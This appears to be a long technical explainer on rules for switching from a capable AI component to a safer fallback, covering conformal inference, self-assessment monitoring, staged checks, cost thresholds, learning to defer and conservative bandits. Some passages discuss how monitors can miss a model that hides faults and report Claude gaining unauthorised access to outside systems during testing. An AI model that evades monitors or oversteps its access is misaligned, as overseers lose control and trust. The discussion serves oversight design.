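Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would swing, with a target error rate of 10%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed correction failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive one stayed near the target. A larger γ makes the correction react faster but also fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds limits on the error over shorter periods and does not require the designer to know in advance how fast conditions will change.

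The update depends on quick feedback. A robot can check its prediction within a fraction of a second, but a law firm may wait years to learn that its advice was wrong.

### Experiments on adaptive switching

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this update to decide when a learned fallback should take over. Its judge predicts how safe an action will be, then revises that estimate when the next camera image arrives. The correction is based on the gap between the two estimates.

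In their harder test, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals while avoiding fixed and movable obstacles. Each rule had 25 runs of 1,000 steps, with these averages per run:

| Switching rule | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, target error rate 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
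| Adaptive, target error rate 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive rule with the 20% target had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold, and used the fallback no more often. Under both rules, though, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without overrides. The table counts steps that the learned judge rated unsafe, not collisions.

Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. Over a long run, it limits the share of steps on which the judge's corrected estimate is too optimistic, but it doesn't cover any individual action. With a target of 20%, the estimate can be too optimistic on one step in five, and nothing prevents those errors from clustering in the same dangerous minute.

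A judge's estimates can also be consistent but wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The gap between the judge's two estimates, which Huriot and colleagues' method relies on, stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because both estimates came from the same mistaken world model. Cao and Bansal also tried using disagreement among a group of prediction models as a warning, but the models' predictions agreed until the car hit the obstacle.

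Cao and Bansal's signal is the difference between what the world model predicted and what the cameras then showed. This difference rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The adaptive update turns recent prediction errors into a radius, and the rule judges each action by the worst situation within that radius of the prediction. The rule starts out cautious, while it has few error measurements, and later becomes more cautious only when the world model has recently been wrong.

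They then made 480 runs with a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Under familiar conditions, all the methods rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the method of Huriot and colleagues rarely helped, while Cao and Bansal's signal and the disagreement signal both did well. When the camera images arrived late, Cao and Bansal's signal rescued twice as many throws as the next best method. However, their signal rises only after a prediction has failed, so it can't stop an irreversible action if no prediction failed beforehand.

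### Asking the capable component to assess itself

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic has its Claude models assess their own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. The assessment covers whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, and it includes a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

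On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't show how much harm both systems missed.

凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the method, puts the added computation at less than 2%. In a comparison of four model sizes, the share of violations caught at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. The signal therefore improves as the capable component does, whereas more capable systems are usually harder for weaker ones to oversee.

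Self-assessment comes after the reply, so a switching rule can't yet use it as a warning signal. When Anthropic tested it as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. A blocked attacker learns which wording triggered the block and tries another. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background and groups the flags by customer each night, so its staff can investigate accounts with many serious flags.

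Self-assessment works much better for detecting misuse by users than for detecting faults in the model itself. In a case of misuse, the evidence is in the user's request, and a model that understands the request well enough to answer it can often see what it is for. If the model has made a mistake, the same misunderstanding will probably affect its assessment. A model that was deliberately hiding something would have reason to hide it here too. Even with misuse, the assessment is not independent. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that has persuaded the model to help may also distort its review. A small separate judge understands less, but it has not been exposed to that conversation. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-checks with fixed limits that the model's arguments cannot override.

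### Staged checks

In the running example, a test with even a 1% false-positive rate flags about 10,000 harmless actions a year and at most 100 harmful ones. One remedy is to check every action with a test that uses few resources, and run a more resource-intensive test only on the actions it flags.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during testing. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had covered only about 141,000 transcripts. It left out the set that contained the fourth incident, so even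 a more careful review of the transcripts it covered would have missed that incident.

Anthropic searched old records, but a switching rule can work the same way if both tests finish before the action takes effect. Write d₁ and f₁ for the shares of harmful and harmless actions that the cheap test flags, and d₂ and f₂ for the shares of those flagged actions that the expensive test flags as well. If the rule overrides only when both tests object, then

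- share of harmful actions stopped = d₁ × d₂
- share of harmless actions overridden = f₁ × f₂

Suppose the cheap test flags 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, and the expensive test flags 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. In the running example, the cheap test passes on 95 harmful actions and about 20,000 harmless ones. The expensive test then stops about 85 of the harmful actions and overrides about 1,000 of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on all million actions, the expensive test alone would stop 90 harmful actions but override about 50,000 harmless ones. If the expensive test costs 100 times as much per action as the cheap one, using both stages costs about 3% as much as running the expensive test on every action.

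The 5% false-alarm rate is probably too optimistic for the second test. Harmless actions that look suspicious to one test tend to look suspicious to another, so the second test will do worse on actions the first has flagged than on a random sample. If it wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, needless overrides rise from about 1,000 to about 6,000. The designer has to measure the second test on actions that the first has already flagged.

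An organisation that fears missed failures more than needless overrides could run both tests on every action and override any that either test flags. If the tests' errors are independent, this rule stops 99.5% of harmful actions, but it also overrides 6.9% of harmless ones, or about 69,000 a year.

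## Setting the threshold from costs and reading the trade-off curve

The designer has to decide how high the warning signal may rise before the fallback takes over. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless override. In the running example, a missed failure is a thousand times as bad, so the rule should override even some actions that are 99.8% likely to be harmless.

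### The break-even chance of harm

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful. Let v be the capable component's advantage on a harmless task and h the extra cost of a harmful action, both compared with using the fallback. If the rule passes the action, the organisation gains v with probability 1 − p and loses h with probability p. On average, passing the action is worth

(1 − p)v − ph

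An override is worth zero on this scale. It is the better choice when passing the action has a negative value, which happens when

p > v/(v + h)

With v = 0.3 and h = 300, the threshold is 0.3/300.3, or about 0.1%. At that level, one action in 1,001 is harmful. Overriding all 1,001 loses 300 tasks on the harmless actions and saves 300 on the harmful one, so the organisation breaks even.

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) re-examines a formula by Pauker and Kassirer, which recommends treatment when the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating one who does not. If the treatment is an override, B is h and H is v, and the two formulas are the same.

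Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. Designers of switching rules can make a related mistake by combining the probability of one event with the loss from another. Suppose one in ten breaches of a company's payment policy causes a loss worth 3,000 tasks, and the other nine do no damage. If the judge estimates the chance of a breach, h is the average loss per breach, or 300 tasks. If the judge estimates the chance of a loss, h is 3,000 tasks. Combining the chance of a breach with an h of 3,000 would make the threshold ten times too low.

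The value of h also depends on how much of the harm the fallback avoids. If the fallback would itself cause half the damage, h is half as large, and the break-even chance roughly doubles.

The formula also works in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20%. A 20% risk is odds of one to four, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A manager who can't put a figure on h may still know the chance of harm at which they would prefer the fallback. If that chance is 5%, they are treating a missed failure as 19 times as bad as a needless override. In the running example, that threshold would be 50 times too high.

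### Likelihood ratios, the Neyman–Pearson lemma and Chow's rule

Many warning scores are not probabilities, but a designer can still use them by comparing how often each score occurs among harmful and harmless actions. The *likelihood ratio* L of a score is its frequency among harmful actions divided by its frequency among harmless ones. A score with L = 20 is 20 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones.

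Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm as L times the odds before anyone saw the score. With π for the base rate, the break-even condition becomes

L > (v/h) × (1 − π)/π

In the running example, v/h is 0.001 and the base-rate odds are 9,999 to one against harm, so the rule should override when L exceeds about 10. If harmful actions became ten times as common, the required ratio would fall to about 1. Because this form separates the quality of the signal from the costs and base rate, a change in either of the latter moves the threshold without requiring a new signal.

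Suppose the designer limits the share of harmless actions that the rule may override. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that, among all the rules within that limit, one that overrides whenever L exceeds some cut-off stops the most harmful actions. Overriding at a higher L stops more harmful actions per needless override, so it is best to override actions with the highest L first and continue down to the limit. If a rule passed actions with L = 50 while overriding actions with L = 5, replacing some of the L = 5 overrides with L = 50 overrides would stop ten times as many harmful actions for the same number of needless overrides.

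The lemma applies to the likelihood ratio, which does not always rise with the raw score. A judge might give its highest scores to security tests that look alarming but are harmless. The designer would then have to measure L for each range of scores and rank the ranges by L.

In 1970, Chow showed when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, it should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c. The break-even rule for overrides is Chow's rule with c = v/(v + h). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that c must lie between the cost of a right answer and the cost of a wrong one. Likewise, an override makes sense only if the fallback's result is worse than a harmless action by the capable component but better than a harmful one.

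Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with two categories and c = 0.2. The classifier answers if it is more than 80% sure, so it doesn't matter whether it is 88% or 96% sure. But in the running example the threshold is 0.1%, so the judge has to distinguish a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance. Few judges have enough data on harmful actions to do that. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier studies found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

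### Two settings in the running example

Suppose the organisation has tested two thresholds on the same warning signal. The loose setting stops 80% of harmful actions and overrides 1% of harmless ones. The strict setting has a lower threshold, so it stops 95% of harmful actions but overrides 10% of harmless ones. The table compares both settings with never overriding and with using only the fallback. Gains are in tasks per year, relative to using only the fallback.

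| Rule | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions overridden | Gain if h = 300 | Gain if h = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 269,970 | −2,700,030 |
| Loose setting | 80 | 9,999 | 290,970 | −303,030 |
| Strict setting | 95 | 99,990 | 268,473 | 119,973 |
| Fallback only | 100 | 999,900 | 0 | 0 |

The loose setting passes 989,901 harmless actions, worth 0.3 tasks each, or 296,970 tasks in total. It misses 20 harmful actions, which subtract 6,000 tasks, leaving 290,970. The strict setting misses only five harmful actions, subtracting 1,500 tasks, but it passes 89,991 fewer harmless ones.

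With h = 300, the strict setting does slightly worse than no override, even though it stops 95% of harmful actions. It flags 95 harmful actions and 99,990 harmless ones, so only 0.095% of flagged actions are harmful, just below the break-even chance of 0.0999%. Under the loose setting, about 0.8% of flagged actions are harmful.

A low threshold can be more wasteful than the average over all flagged actions suggests. The strict setting flags everything the loose setting flags, plus another 15 harmful actions and 89,991 harmless ones. Only one in 6,000 of these additional actions is harmful. Overriding them loses about 27,000 tasks and saves 4,500. A designer considering a lower threshold should therefore look only at the additional actions it would flag.

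If each harmful action does 100 times as much damage, the break-even chance falls to about one in 100,000, and the ranking reverses. Compared with using only the fallback, the strict setting now gains about 120,000 tasks, the loose setting loses about 303,000, and never overriding loses 2.7 million.

The best of the four rules depends on h as follows:

- Below about 37 tasks, never override.
- From 37 to 1,800, use the loose setting.
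- From 1,800 to 54,000, use the strict setting.
- Above 54,000, use only the fallback.

The organisation therefore doesn't need a precise figure for h. Even if the true value is six times higher or eight times lower than its estimate of 300, the loose setting is still about as good as any other. The base rate matters in the same way, because expected damage depends on the number of harmful actions multiplied by the cost of each. With more than about 600 harmful actions a year instead of 100, the strict setting would be better even at h = 300.

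Medical researchers make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit. With t for the threshold probability and n for the number of cases, it is

net benefit = (true alarms)/n − (false alarms)/n × t/(1 − t)

The last factor converts false alarms into the equivalent number of missed cases. In the running example it is 0.001, so the 9,999 needless overrides under the loose setting count as about ten missed failures. The net benefit is 80 − 10 = 70 harmful actions prevented per million. Under the strict setting, it is 95 − 100 = −5. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, requires a classifier to outperform both treating every patient and treating none. A switching rule should likewise outperform both the capable component alone and the fallback alone.

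### The trade-off curve

The *trade-off curve* plots a signal's usefulness against its safety at every threshold. *Usefulness* is the share of the capable component's advantage that remains under the switching rule, and *safety* is the share of harmful actions that the rule stops. Never overriding gives 100% usefulness and no safety, and using only the fallback gives the opposite. The loose setting has 99% usefulness and 80% safety, and the strict setting has 90% usefulness and 95% safety.

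The curve is steep at first and then flattens. Moving from no override to the loose setting lowers usefulness by one percentage point and raises safety by 80 points. Moving from the loose setting to the strict one lowers usefulness by another nine points and raises safety by 15. Giving up the remaining 90 points of usefulness raises safety by only five points.

Engineers usually plot the share of harmful cases flagged against the share of harmless cases flagged, which they call an ROC curve (for receiver operating characteristic). On such a graph, Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, draw straight lines through points with the same expected cost. In the terms used here, the slope of these lines is

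(v × number of harmless actions)/(h × number of harmful actions)

In the running example, the slope is about 10, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile if each additional percentage point of needless overrides adds at least ten points of safety. Moving from no override to the loose setting adds 80 points of safety per point of needless overrides, but moving from the loose setting to the strict one adds only 1.7. With h at 30,000, the required gain falls to 0.1, and the strict setting is easily worthwhile.

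Some settings on the graph are never worth using. One that stopped 75% of harmful actions and overrode 2% of harmless ones would be worse than the loose setting on both counts, so the loose setting *dominates* it. A mixture of two settings can also beat a setting that neither dominates alone. For example, a setting that stops 85% of harmful actions and overrides 8% of harmless ones is safer than the loose setting and overrides fewer harmless actions than the strict one. But if the organisation used the strict setting for a randomly chosen third of its actions and the loose setting for the rest, it would also stop 85% of harmful actions while overriding only 4% of harmless ones.

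Mixtures of two settings lie on the straight line between them. Provost and Fawcett therefore join the best points with straight lines to form an outer boundary called the convex hull. They prove that some point on this boundary has the lowest expected cost, whatever the costs and the base rate. A designer can therefore discard every setting inside the hull before anyone agrees on the value of h.

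A better signal shifts the whole trade-off curve. Even with the higher estimate of its false-alarm rate, the staged check described earlier would stop 85.5% of harmful actions and override only 0.6% of harmless ones. It dominates the loose setting and would raise the annual gain from 290,970 to 293,820 tasks, before subtracting the resources needed to run the tests.

### Maximising value and obeying a cap

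To maximise expected value, the organisation has to express harm in the same units as the benefits, which is difficult when the benefits are completed tasks and the harm is an injury or a leak of medical records. Many organisations and regulators set a cap instead, such as at most ten missed failures a year.

In the running example, the loose setting misses 20 harmful actions, which exceeds that cap, and the strict setting misses five, which is safer than necessary. If the system uses the strict setting for a randomly chosen two-thirds of actions and the loose setting for the rest, it misses ten harmful actions on average, overrides 7% of harmless ones and gains 275,972 tasks.

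With the cap, the organisation loses a net 15,000 or so tasks a year compared with the loose setting, and it prevents ten more missed failures. That net figure already includes a saving of 300 tasks for each failure prevented, so the organisation gives up about 1,800 tasks of useful work for every additional harmful action it stops. A cap therefore implies how much work a harmful action is worth preventing, even when nobody has stated a figure. If 1,800 tasks seems far too much or too little to give up, the cap is probably wrong.

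The mixture also meets the cap only on average. If each of the 100 harmful actions has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the rule will miss more than ten in about 42% of years. With the strict setting alone, that would happen in about 1% of years. Anyone who sets a cap should say whether it applies to the average or to each year.

Randomising can seem an odd way to handle safety, since a coin toss decides whether a suspicious action goes ahead. It is often unnecessary. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, studied classifiers that may decline to answer, with three different goals:

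- minimise the total cost of errors and declined cases
- answer as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among the answered cases below a limit
- minimise that error rate while answering at least a given share of cases

The best strategy has the same form for all of them. The classifier answers when its expected error is below a threshold, declines when it is above, and may need to randomise when it is exactly at the threshold. If the score varies continuously, almost no cases fall exactly at the threshold. An organisation with a continuous score could test a threshold between its two settings, which may well do better than randomising between them. Randomising is more useful when scores are coarse, as when a language model rates risk from one to ten.

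A cap can also apply to the number of overrides, for instance when the fallback is a small team of people. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that finding the best rule under such a cap is NP-hard if the rule may not randomise, so no known method is fast in every case. Without randomising, the rule must treat all cases with the same features alike, and choosing which of these groups to send to the team is like packing a knapsack with objects of different sizes. Randomising lets the rule send part of a group, and the problem then has a simple solution, which is to override only when the benefit exceeds a fixed threshold.

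Suppose the team in the running example can take only 5,000 tasks a year, but the loose setting flags 10,079. If the team takes a random half of the flagged tasks, it stops about 40 harmful actions, and the annual gain is about 280,400 tasks.

### When the fallback is better at some tasks than others

The calculations so far use the same v for every task, but a real fallback may be nearly as good as the capable component at some tasks and very poor at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which accounts for this variation. Its example is a program that detects melanoma and can pass a case to a doctor. The program is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so Chow's rule would have it decline those cases. But if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove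 that Chow's approach is the special case in which the doctor is equally good at every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all wrong answers are equally bad, the best rule is for the classifier to defer when its chance of being right on a case is no higher than the expert's. For overrides where errors are not equally bad, the threshold is still v/(v + h), but with the values of v and h for that task.

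Suppose half the tasks in the running example are easy and half are hard. The capable component completes 90% of both, while the fallback completes 88% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. The averages are the same as before, but v is 0.02 for easy tasks and 0.58 for hard ones. The break-even chance of harm is about one in 15,000 for an easy task and one in 520 for a hard one. The rule should therefore trigger an override on much weaker suspicion for easy tasks, because using the fallback barely lowers the completion rate.

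If harmful actions are equally common in both halves, the best choice is the strict setting for easy tasks and the loose setting for hard ones. The annual gain rises from 290,970 to 292,320 tasks, and the expected number of missed failures falls from 20 to 12.5. Both improve with the same signal because the organisation now overrides mainly on tasks the fallback can do.

A fixed cost for each override also changes the threshold. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes the cost of deferring as the cost of the expert's errors plus a constant for consulting the expert. If each override used staff time worth 0.1 tasks, the break-even chance in the running example would rise from 0.10% to 0.13%.

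Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated annotator based on the answers of real people. The annotator alone was right about 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The classifier answered about half the cases itself and got 99.2% of those right. An alternative method, which estimated the confidence of the classifier and the annotator separately and chose whichever was higher, reached only 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. Combining the two can improve accuracy, but the improvement depends on the rule for choosing between them.

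A learned rule can also fail by never deferring. This happened with one earlier method in the experiments. Its classifier had learned the training examples almost perfectly, so deferring seemed unnecessary during training. Designers should therefore train a switching rule on cases the capable component has not seen.

The other failure appeared when Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets. They measured the gap between how often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and how often it wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.449 for the two combined. A combined system can be worse than both of its parts, so testing only the parts is not enough.

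Researchers disagree about whether to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Joint training lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. In 200 simulated problems with very simple classifiers, it improved accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over separate training. But *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that retraining an existing predictor is often too expensive. Its method trains only the deferral rule, with a guarantee that the training objective leads towards the best rule. This suits a switching rule better, because the designer usually has to accept the capable component as it is. Papers from 2026 study rules that keep learning while in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts that change, and *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026)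 covers correcting an expert's answer after asking for it.

### How uncertain the safety axis is

An organisation can measure a rule's usefulness much more precisely than its safety, because harmless actions are plentiful and harmful ones are scarce. If a rule overrides 1,000 of 10,000 harmless test actions, the true share it overrides is probably between 9.4% and 10.6%. If it stops 95 of 100 harmful test actions, the true share it stops could be between about 89% and 98%, at 95% confidence.

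That range comes from the Wilson formula. The more familiar method, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, gives 91% to 99%. For a rule that stops 100 out of 100, the bell-curve method gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty, while the Wilson formula gives 96% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that bell-curve intervals fail badly on small test sets, and recommends the Wilson formula or a simple Bayesian calculation.

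Uncertainty about the share of harmful actions stopped matters most when harm is severe. With h = 30,000, the strict setting gains about 210,000 tasks a year if it stops 98% of harmful actions, but loses about 60,000 if it stops 89%. A test on 100 harmful actions is therefore not enough to decide whether the organisation should use the capable component at all. With h = 300, the same uncertainty changes the gain by only about 2,700 tasks a year.

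It also affects caps on error rates. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and chose a threshold for each that just kept the observed error rate within a 5% cap. The true error rate was above the cap about half the time. The earlier method of using the tenth-lowest of 99 harmful actions' scores as the threshold has the same weakness. It limits the miss rate to 10% on average across possible sets of records, but for any one set there is about a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%.

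Tong and colleagues solve the problem by choosing a stricter threshold. If the designer sets it at the r-th lowest of n harmful scores, the chance of breaking the cap is at most the chance of fewer than r misses among n actions when each action is missed with probability equal to the cap. For 95% confidence in a cap of 10%, the designer must use the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores instead of the tenth. For a cap of 5% at the same confidence, the designer needs at least 59 harmful test cases, even when using the lowest score.

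They also applied the method to predictions of mass killings by governments. Only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of one. Their results suggest that analysts who want to be 90% confident of missing no more than a fifth of future mass killings may have to accept false alarms in up to about 40% of the cases where none follows.

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the rule of three says that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that limit is one in 1,000, because a system that failed that often would get through all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. Drug regulators use the rule to put an upper limit on how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that this figure can be much higher than the true frequency,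 since it is an upper limit and not an estimate.

In the running example, a failure rate just below one in 1,000 could still mean nearly 1,000 missed failures a year, ten times as many as the capable component causes without any override. A random sample of 3,000 of that component's actions has about a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones, so a test of that size would probably find no missed failures even if the switching rule did nothing. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no missed failures. Confirming the strict setting's rate of five per million would take about 600,000 such trials, which is more than seven months of the organisation's work.

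## Capping the total loss while the capable component is tried out

Trials on that scale usually have to use real work. An organisation with a new capable component does not know the component's advantage or base rate, so it cannot calculate the break-even threshold. It can still set a *loss budget* before the trial, which limits how far results may fall short of what the fallback alone would have earned.

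### Bandits with a default option

In the *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and can play one per round. The player can learn about a machine only by playing it, and rounds spent on a poor machine cost money. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with always playing the best machine. Good methods keep regret growing much more slowly than the number of rounds, but they experiment freely at the start, when they may earn far less than the player's old favourite would have.

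*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) added a limit on those early losses. Its example is a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns money from clicks on its website and can never afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level. The existing page is the default, and there are K alternatives. In a switching rule, the default corresponds to the fallback, and the alternatives correspond to the capable component or different versions of it.

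Average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write μ₀ for the default's average reward, μ(s) for that of the option used in round s, and α for the share the company is prepared to lose. The constraint is

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t, for every t

The left side minus the right side is the part of the loss budget that remains.

Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. The required total then rises by 0.45 each round, so every default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, which would take 0.45 out of the budget, so the company needs nine default rounds before each trial. Those nine rounds earn 4.5, exactly the total required at the end of round ten, when the trial takes place. The number of default rounds needed per trial is (1 − α)/α, whatever the default earns, so it rises to 99 if α is 0.01.

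An ordinary A/B test that sends 10% of visitors to a new page could give Zonlex similar protection, since the other 90% would still bring in 90% of the revenue. But the share would stay at 10% even if the new page did well, and someone would have to decide when to end the test. With the budget, good results allow more trials, because an option that earns 0.6 on average adds 0.15 to the budget each time Zonlex uses it.

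### Conservative UCB, step by step

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose is called Conservative UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In each round t it does the following:

1. For each alternative i, take the average reward so far and a margin of error √(ψ/Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is the number of times the company has tried i and ψ is a factor that grows very slowly. The average plus the margin is the upper bound. The average minus the margin is the lower bound, or zero if the result is negative. Long use has made the default's average known, so both of its bounds are μ₀.
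2. Pick the option with the highest upper bound. It may have done well, or it may have had too few trials for anyone to rule out that it is good.
3. Calculate a pessimistic budget. Count every past round, and the proposed one, at the present lower bound of the option used, then subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the pessimistic budget is zero or more, use the option from step 2. Otherwise use the default.

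The designer chooses ψ so that all the margins hold in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. If they hold, the true budget is always at least as large as the pessimistic one, so the company meets the constraint throughout.

If nobody knows the default's average, the algorithm can estimate that too, and the added loss from caution stays of the same order. But a rule that allows for error in the default and the alternative separately may count the same error twice. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by directly estimating the difference between the two. In its experiments, the default had to act much less often.

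### What the protection costs

Over n rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is the value of ψ after n rounds, which grows at most logarithmically. The first term is what ordinary UCB loses while learning. The second is the price of the constraint, and it doubles if the company halves α.

The constraint adds to the total loss rather than multiplying it because the algorithm soon stops trying bad options. If Δᵢ is the gap between option i and the best one, UCB stops using option i after roughly 4L/Δᵢ² trials, so all the trials of i together can take only about 6L/Δᵢ out of the pessimistic budget. Each default round puts αμ₀ back, so dividing the total withdrawn by αμ₀ gives a limit on the number of default rounds. If the default is nearly as good as the best option, those rounds lose very little, and the constraint adds little to the total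 loss even when α is small.

The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to use the default until the company has saved enough to cover the most that ordinary UCB could lose over the whole period, then run UCB without further checks. With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, that loss is on the order of √(4 × 10,000) = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Saving 0.05 per default round, the company would need 4,000 rounds before its first trial, whereas Conservative UCB can make its first trial in round ten. BudgetFirst's worst-case regret is about 1/(αμ₀) times that of ordinary UCB, which is 20 times here.

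No method can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some set of rewards, any algorithm that meets the constraint has regret of at least the order of K/(αμ₀) or √(Kn), whichever is larger. This matches their upper bound except for the logarithmic factor. The proof requires the constraint to hold only in the last round, so in the worst case a company gains nothing by dropping the protection in earlier rounds.

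The extra loss is larger if rewards follow no stable pattern. In the *adversarial* setting, an opponent who knows the algorithm, but not its random choices, sets the alternatives' rewards. For the method Wu and colleagues analyse, the extra loss is then on the order of KL²/(αμ₀)². If αμ₀ is 0.05, squaring raises the factor 1/(αμ₀) from 20 to 400. They left open whether a better method or proof could reduce this loss.

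Their simulations used a default with an average reward of 0.5, one better alternative at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. One series fixed the length at 10,000 rounds and varied α, and the other fixed α at 0.1 and varied the length. Each data point averaged about 4,000 runs. The constraint increased regret more as α approached zero, but over long periods Conservative UCB did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Having to learn the default's average reward made little difference. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had very low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds, because it is designed to meet the constraint only at the end. In the worst-case theory, the constraint adds the same regret whether it applies throughout or only at the end, but in the simulations, being free to explore early reduced regret.

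### Less cautious accounting

Conservative UCB often uses the default more than the constraint requires. With four alternatives, δ at one in 10,000 and Wu and colleagues' tighter formula for ψ, an option that averages 0.6 needs about 50 trials before its lower bound rises above zero. Until then, the algorithm counts each trial as a loss of 0.45, although the average trial is a gain of 0.15, so those 50 trials require about 450 default rounds.

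Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, confirmed that the extra regret comes from how the algorithm estimates its budget. In their simulations, a version that could check the true budget had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB. Their own algorithm adds up the rewards received and subtracts a single allowance for luck, instead of using a separate lower bound for each option. If the most promising option is too risky, it looks for the most promising one that the budget can cover before resorting to the default.

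They tested the changes on 70 problems with ten options each, over a million rounds, with α at 5% and the fourth-best option as the default. Even on the problem where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, it cut regret by more than 51%. The new accounting alone cut it by 43%, and the new way of choosing options by 12%.

Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, go further and apply the constraint to rewards actually received. A start-up must pay its debts from actual income, and a 99% chance that its expected income is high enough may not satisfy its creditors. Their rule allows a trial only if the total so far would still be high enough after a reward of zero. This is the nine-to-one arithmetic above, and the constraint is certain to hold if the default's reward is known and no reward is below zero. A trial that earns the maximum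 of 1 adds 0.55 to the budget, enough to allow another trial immediately. The extra regret has a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds. In their simulations, with 24 to 144 options, regret was well below that of Conservative UCB.

The same paper also covers organisations that dislike fluctuating results. It gives each option a score that rises with its average reward and falls with its variance. Switching between options with different averages adds variance, so using the default adds to this kind of budget only if the default's score is high enough. Frequent overrides can therefore make results less steady, even when each component is steady alone.

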